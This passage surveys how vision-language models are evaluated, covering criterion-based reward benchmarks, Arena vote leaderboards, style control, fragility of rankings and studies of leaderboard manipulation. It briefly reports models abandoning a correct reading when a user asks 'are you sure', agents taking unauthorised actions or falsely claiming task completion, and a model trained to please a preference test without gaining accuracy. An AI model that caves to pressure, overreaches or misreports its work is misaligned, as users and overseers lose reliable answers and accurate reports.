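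### When the better answer depends on the criterion

All four benchmarks give each pair one correct label. That is reasonable for many pairs, such as one in which an answer mentions a ball that isn't in the dog photo. But when both answers are true and one is longer, the correct label depends on what the reader wants. VL-RewardBench drops pairs that differ only in style, while Multimodal RewardBench keeps 654 pairs in which both answers are equally correct or incorrect and labels them by which answer people preferred.

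*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 3,725 pairs of answers covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. It is also called Omni-RewardBench but is unrelated to the one from 2026. Each question includes a written criterion, and the label marks the answer that meets it better, or a tie. "A green sofa" could win if the criterion is brevity and lose to a longer true description if the criterion is detail, so a reward model that gives each answer one fixed score would get at least one of these comparisons wrong.

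On questions about images with text answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 76.3% of the time when ties were excluded and 63.8% when they were included. Some of that drop is expected, because guessing among three options is right only a third of the time. A reward model that outputs a score also needs a threshold for how close two scores must be to count as a tie. Jin and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the test itself, which slightly inflates the accuracy of such models.

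Training on ordinary preference data did not teach a reward model to follow criteria. MiniCPM-o-2.6 scored 51.9% on the image questions, with ties included, before this training, 49.8% after training on general preference pairs alone, and 60.2% when the training also included 69,000 pairs with stated criteria. GPT-4o wrote those criteria to fit one answer or the other in existing pairs. As a useful side effect, a reward model cannot determine the label from the wording of the two answers without the criterion. It may still not need the image, though, since it can often check brevity or tone from the text.

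The benchmark's criteria are much more varied than its annotators, who were three doctoral students in computer science. Jin and colleagues discarded 15% of the pairs with valid criteria because the labels conflicted.

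## Ranking chat models by human votes

Public voting sites collect preferences from anyone who wants to try a chat model, whereas the labels in reward-model benchmarks come from small groups of annotators or from other models. A user uploads an image and asks a question, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The user then picks the better answer, calls it a tie or marks both as bad, sometimes after asking a few more questions.

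Since June 2024, Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, has run a leaderboard of this kind for models that accept images. The launch post, LMSYS's *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024), lists nine models and 17,429 votes from the first two weeks. By October 2025, LMArena's *Vision Arena* (2025) page listed 79 models and 532,681 votes.

### From votes to scores

Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, describe how the site calculates its scores. It runs the Bradley-Terry formula in reverse, choosing one strength for each model so that the differences in strength best predict all the votes. A win over a strong model therefore raises a score more than a win over a weak one. The site then stretches the strengths onto a scale borrowed from chess. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WildVision*, used the same scale for a smaller voting site. If models A and B have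 scores $R_A$ and $R_B$,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

(The launch post prints $e$ in place of 10, apparently by mistake.)

On 13 March 2026, the table from Arena (2026) held 694,202 votes on 102 models. Some of its rows are below, with the range of ranks that Arena considers compatible with the votes.

| Place | Developer | Score | Votes | Range of places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
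| 1 | Google | 1288 ± 8 | 13,037 | 1–4 |
| 2 | Google | 1279 ± 10 | 6,186 | 1–5 |
| 3 | OpenAI | 1278 ± 13 | 2,922 | 1–6 |
| 4 | Google | 1274 ± 8 | 12,634 | 1–6 |
| 50 | Google | 1158 ± 8 | 18,028 | 42–60 |
| 102 | Microsoft | 883 ± 18 | 1,401 | 102 |

First and fourth place are 14 points apart. By the formula, the first model should win about 52% of its comparisons with the fourth, 68% with the 50th, and 91% with the last, counting a tie as half a win. The board clearly separates strong models from weak ones, but a user who switched between the top four would hardly notice a difference.

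The 14-point gap is probably not pure chance, since its margin of error is about 11 points if the errors in the two scores are independent. The 9-point gap between first and second has a margin of about 13, so those two could easily be in the wrong order. New models move the most. On 15 February, Arena (2026) ranked a new ByteDance model third, with a score of 1267 ± 16 based on 1,491 votes. Four weeks later, with twice as many votes, it was sixth with 1254.

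The March table is too old to show which model is best now. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena has since added models including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to the vision board.

In May 2026, Arena also began counting votes from ordinary chats with a single model. It had been converting 10% of these chats into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons tended to favor the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena corrected for both biases by adding terms to the regression that produces the scores.

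### Who votes and what they ask

VisionArena contains 230,000 conversations in 138 languages, collected from about 73,000 users between February and September 2024. Of the conversations, 200,000 are ordinary chats and 30,000 are comparisons with a vote. Most of the questions require reading text in the image, and many are homework problems or questions about diagrams. People also ask for help with code, explanations of jokes and the names of paintings or places. Lu and colleagues had 8,076 votes, mostly on questions that asked a model to recognise, describe or analyse something. Their users favoured images from entertainment, especially games and films.

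Chou and colleagues found that ordinary chats contained more homework, coding and diagrams, while comparisons contained more captions, jokes and creative writing. They suspect that people who chat with one model are more interested in free help with their daily tasks. A ranking based only on comparisons would give captions and jokes more weight than they have in daily use. Counting votes from converted chats should help, since Arena reports that these chats have longer and harder prompts.

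The main argument for votes is that users ask questions they want answered, about images that a benchmark's designers would not have thought of. In an example from the launch post, a user uploaded a photo of a car's dashboard and asked how fast the engine was turning. Claude 3 Opus answered 1650–1700 rpm and GPT-4o answered about 1658, probably because the clock showed 16:58. The user pointed out that the needle was at 1000, and both models agreed. When the user then asked "are you sure", Claude changed its answer to about 1500 and GPT-4o answered that the engine was off. A test with a single question and a fixed answer would have shown the first error but not how easily both models changed their answers when questioned.

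New questions also make it harder for a developer to train on the answers, because memorising a public benchmark doesn't help a model with a new photo. But some questions recur often. In July 2025, Arena said its filter for very common prompts removed around 10% of all votes.

However, the voters are self-selected. From the languages and topics in the data, Chou and colleagues infer that most of them live in North America, Europe or East Asia and work in science or engineering. Medical images and requests for visual assistance are rare. Blind people who rely on a description cannot check it against the photo, so they are the least able to vote against an invented detail such as a handrail, even though such errors matter most to them.

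### How style affects votes

To measure the effect of style, Chou and colleagues added terms to the regression. For a comparison between models A and B,

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^{\top} z),$$

where $\beta$ is a model's strength and $z$ lists the differences in style between the two answers, such as length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The regression estimates the coefficients $\gamma$ from the votes along with the strengths. If longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the length coefficient takes the credit and the models' strengths don't. This is style control.

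The table gives the coefficients for length and specificity. The team measured specificity as the number of named things in an answer. The last column gives the share of votes that marked both answers as bad.

| Type of question | Length | Named things | Both bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captioning | 0.46 | 0.09 | 11.3% |
| Creative writing | 0.36 | 0.12 | 14.2% |
| Humour | 0.30 | 0.12 | 18.5% |
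| Reading text | 0.25 | 0.14 | 20.6% |
| Coding | 0.20 | 0.12 | 29.4% |
| Homework | 0.19 | 0.08 | 31.1% |

Length had the largest effect on captions. If two models are equally strong, the one whose answer is one unit longer on the paper's normalised scale would win 61% of votes on captions ($\sigma(0.46) = 0.61$) but only 55% on homework. Those advantages equal about 80 and 33 points on the leaderboard's scale. Formatting had a much smaller effect. InternVL2-26B, an open model that writes unusually long answers, ranked seventh for captioning but ninth overall, and it fell in most categories once the team controlled for style.

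Chou and colleagues suggest that style decides the vote on captions because most models now describe the main content of a picture correctly. They cite the low share of "both bad" votes as support. But the share would also be low if voters overlooked mistakes, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A student can often tell that a homework solution is wrong, for instance because the result isn't among the options, but a fluent caption gives a user no reason to check small details in the picture.

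For questions that ask what or who is in a picture, naming more things had a larger effect (0.25) than length did (0.17). Users who want a name understandably prefer an answer that gives one. The count of named things includes wrong names, so this preference could also reward guesses, much as informativeness bias does in automated judges.

Style control also depends on which votes go into the fit. The length coefficient over all questions was 0.27, which corrects too little for captions and too much for homework. In August 2025, Arena stopped using style control by default on its leaderboard for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. A longer answer may also win because it contains more of what the user wanted, in which case correcting for length removes some credit for real quality.

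### Errors that the voter misses

Suppose a user asks two models for the breed of a dog in a photo. One incorrectly answers, "This is a Lagotto Romagnolo." The other correctly answers, "This may be a Miniature Poodle." The user doesn't know dog breeds and votes for the more confident answer.

Style control cannot correct this vote. The two answers are nearly the same length, use no formatting and name one breed each, so the style terms are close to zero. The regression attributes the win to the strength of the model that got the breed wrong. It could correct for errors only if $z$ included the number of false claims in each answer, and someone would have to check the answers against the image to count them.

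Even uncommon errors of this kind can change a ranking. Suppose two models are otherwise equal, but one adds an attractive false detail to 20% of its answers. If voters miss the error and prefer those answers 60% of the time, the model wins $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 52\%$ of all comparisons. That win rate corresponds to a 14-point lead, the gap between first and fourth place in the March table. If the false detail also makes the answer longer, style control removes part of the advantage, but it would do the same to a true detail of equal length.

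Chou and colleagues say that their data measures preferences rather than factual accuracy. To compare users with experts, they had four doctoral students label 516 comparisons. The resulting model scores correlated at 0.88 with the scores from users' votes. On 100 comparisons, users and experts chose the same answer 72% of the time when ties were left out, while the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. Lu and colleagues found 72.5% agreement between users and two experts, also on 100 samples.

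These results suggest that ordinary users vote about as sensibly as researchers do. They don't show that either group caught the errors, because Chou and colleagues asked the students which answer they preferred, and Lu and colleagues compared expert votes with user votes. If experts also like full, confident answers and seldom check small details, the two groups will agree while making the same mistakes. Neither study compared votes with expert checks of each claim against the image.

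Agreement with an automated judge has the same limitation. Chou and colleagues selected 500 prompts and had GPT-4o compare each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. For 16 models, the resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the public leaderboard, which makes the test an inexpensive way to predict votes. But GPT-4o often chooses the fuller answer even when the image contradicts it, and some of the agreement may arise because voters do the same.

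In October 2026, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, a leaderboard that measures failures more directly. It uses real agent sessions, and its signals include unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have completed a task. The announcement doesn't mention images, and the Arena site lists the index separately from the vision board. None of the signals named in the announcement measures whether a model described a photo correctly, though agent sessions may well include photos.

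### How few votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model first. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores exactly.

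| Data | Votes | Removed to change first place | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena (text) | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| MT-bench, expert votes (text) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

In the two votes on Chatbot Arena, a GPT-4 model lost to Vicuna-13B, in 43rd place, and to another model in 45th. The formula gives such upsets a very low probability, so each one has a large effect on the score. Without these two votes, the GPT-4 model moved from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4.

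This is a worst case, since it removes the votes that matter most. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that changing votes at random barely affected the overall order. The basketball data is also fragile, which suggests that the problem is a close race at the top rather than anything peculiar to chat models. Huang and colleagues credit the stability of MT-bench to its expert voters and carefully written questions. MT-bench also covers only six models, and a clear lead for the top model would also make the ranking stable.

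Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to remove 50 votes or reverse 25 to change first place in the vision data. Their search probably missed the smaller set of 28 removals. They also report that adding new votes, up to 5% of the total, did not change first place. This is hard to believe, because reversing a vote amounts to removing it and adding its opposite, so if 25 reversals are enough, about 50 well-chosen additions should be too. Their search may have missed those additions, so the result is weak evidence that the vision leaderboard can withstand fake votes.

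The team also tried a stricter test, in which one model must overtake another by more than the uncertainty in both scores. Passing it took 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. Reading a leaderboard by each model's range of places therefore protects against much, but not all, of this fragility.

### Picking the best of many versions

A developer can also test several versions of a model under false names and release the one that scores best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta on the main board shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the vision board. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on these boards.

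Testing many versions raises the winner's score even if all of them are equally good, because the best score is usually a lucky one. To demonstrate this, the team submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a vision-language model from Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097.

The dispute is about the size of the effect. One passage of the paper gives the simulated gain as about 50 points for 20 versions, and another gives it as about 100 points for 10 versions. Arena replied that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It calculated that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also noted that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's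 margin of error.

Arena's figure is plausible. In the March table, a model with about 3,000 votes has a margin of error of 12 or 13 points, or a standard deviation of about 6. The highest score among 50 equally good versions would on average be 2.25 standard deviations too high, or about 14 points. With 16 versions, the number Meta tested on the vision leaderboard, the gain would be about 11 points. That is small compared with the range of scores in the table, but it would have moved the fourth-place model in March up to second.

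When the versions really differ, the advantage persists. Arena sees this as a benefit, because its votes help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues see it as fitting models to the Arena. Which view is right depends on whether the version voters like most is also the most accurate. Choosing among 16 versions by votes is a form of best-of-N selection with the voters as the reward model, and it favours errors that voters miss as well as better answers.

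Chou and colleagues present as a success a result that fits this worry. They trained a Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion parameters on 100,000 conversations from their site. On WildVision's test of user preferences, which an automated judge scores, it scored 56.9, against 47.2 for Meta's own chat version. But it did worse than Meta's version on HallusionBench, a test of visual errors (45.2 against 48.6), and on MMMU, a set of college-level problems (43.0 against 50.7). Meta used at least 30 times as much training data, which may explain the lower accuracy. The higher preference score shows that a model can learn what this kind of test rewards without becoming more accurate.

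Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and suggested a limit of three private versions per developer at a time. Arena kept private testing open to all developers. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version.

### Deliberate manipulation

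In *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues estimate how far a dishonest developer could move a model on the leaderboard. They simulated attacks using about 100,000 public votes on 55 models from the main Arena, not the vision board. They capped the dishonest votes and the votes on chosen questions at 10,000, about 10% of the total, and added at most ten copies of an existing model.

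| Type of manipulation | Largest rise |
| --- | --- |
| Dishonest votes | 20 places |
| Extra models entered to distort the scores | 15 places |
| Honest votes on questions chosen to suit one model | 15 places |
| Extra models and chosen questions together | 45 places |

These are the most extreme cases. The combined attack moved only nine models by more than ten places, and models near the top were harder to move by dishonest voting. Raising a model two or three places was much easier and often took less than 2% of the votes. The easiest models to move were those just below a cluster of others, because gaining a few points moved them past several rivals.

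The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the board. If the same holds for images, getting the same effect on a vision board with 694,202 votes would take about 14,000 votes, compared with 2,000 in this dataset. Size gives some protection, but a developer with enough at stake might still make the effort.

Arena already filters out voters with statistically unusual patterns, limits repeated prompts and discards conversations in which a user tries to find out which model is answering. Fleisig and colleagues recommend verified accounts and a limit on how many comparisons a user can view without voting. They also suggest accepting fewer similar entries or giving less weight to wins by weak models, to limit the effect of extra models. In their test, the weighting cut the largest rise in rank from 15 places to 8, but the average rise stayed about the same.

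Manipulation is hardest to police when people vote honestly on chosen questions, since each vote reflects a real preference. The proposed remedy is to group questions, for example by language, and give each group equal weight. But someone has to define the groups, and the manipulation worked almost as well when the researchers grouped questions by traits such as creativity or mathematical content. A vision leaderboard could also group questions by image type. A developer whose model reads charts unusually well could move up the ranking by having people upload more charts.
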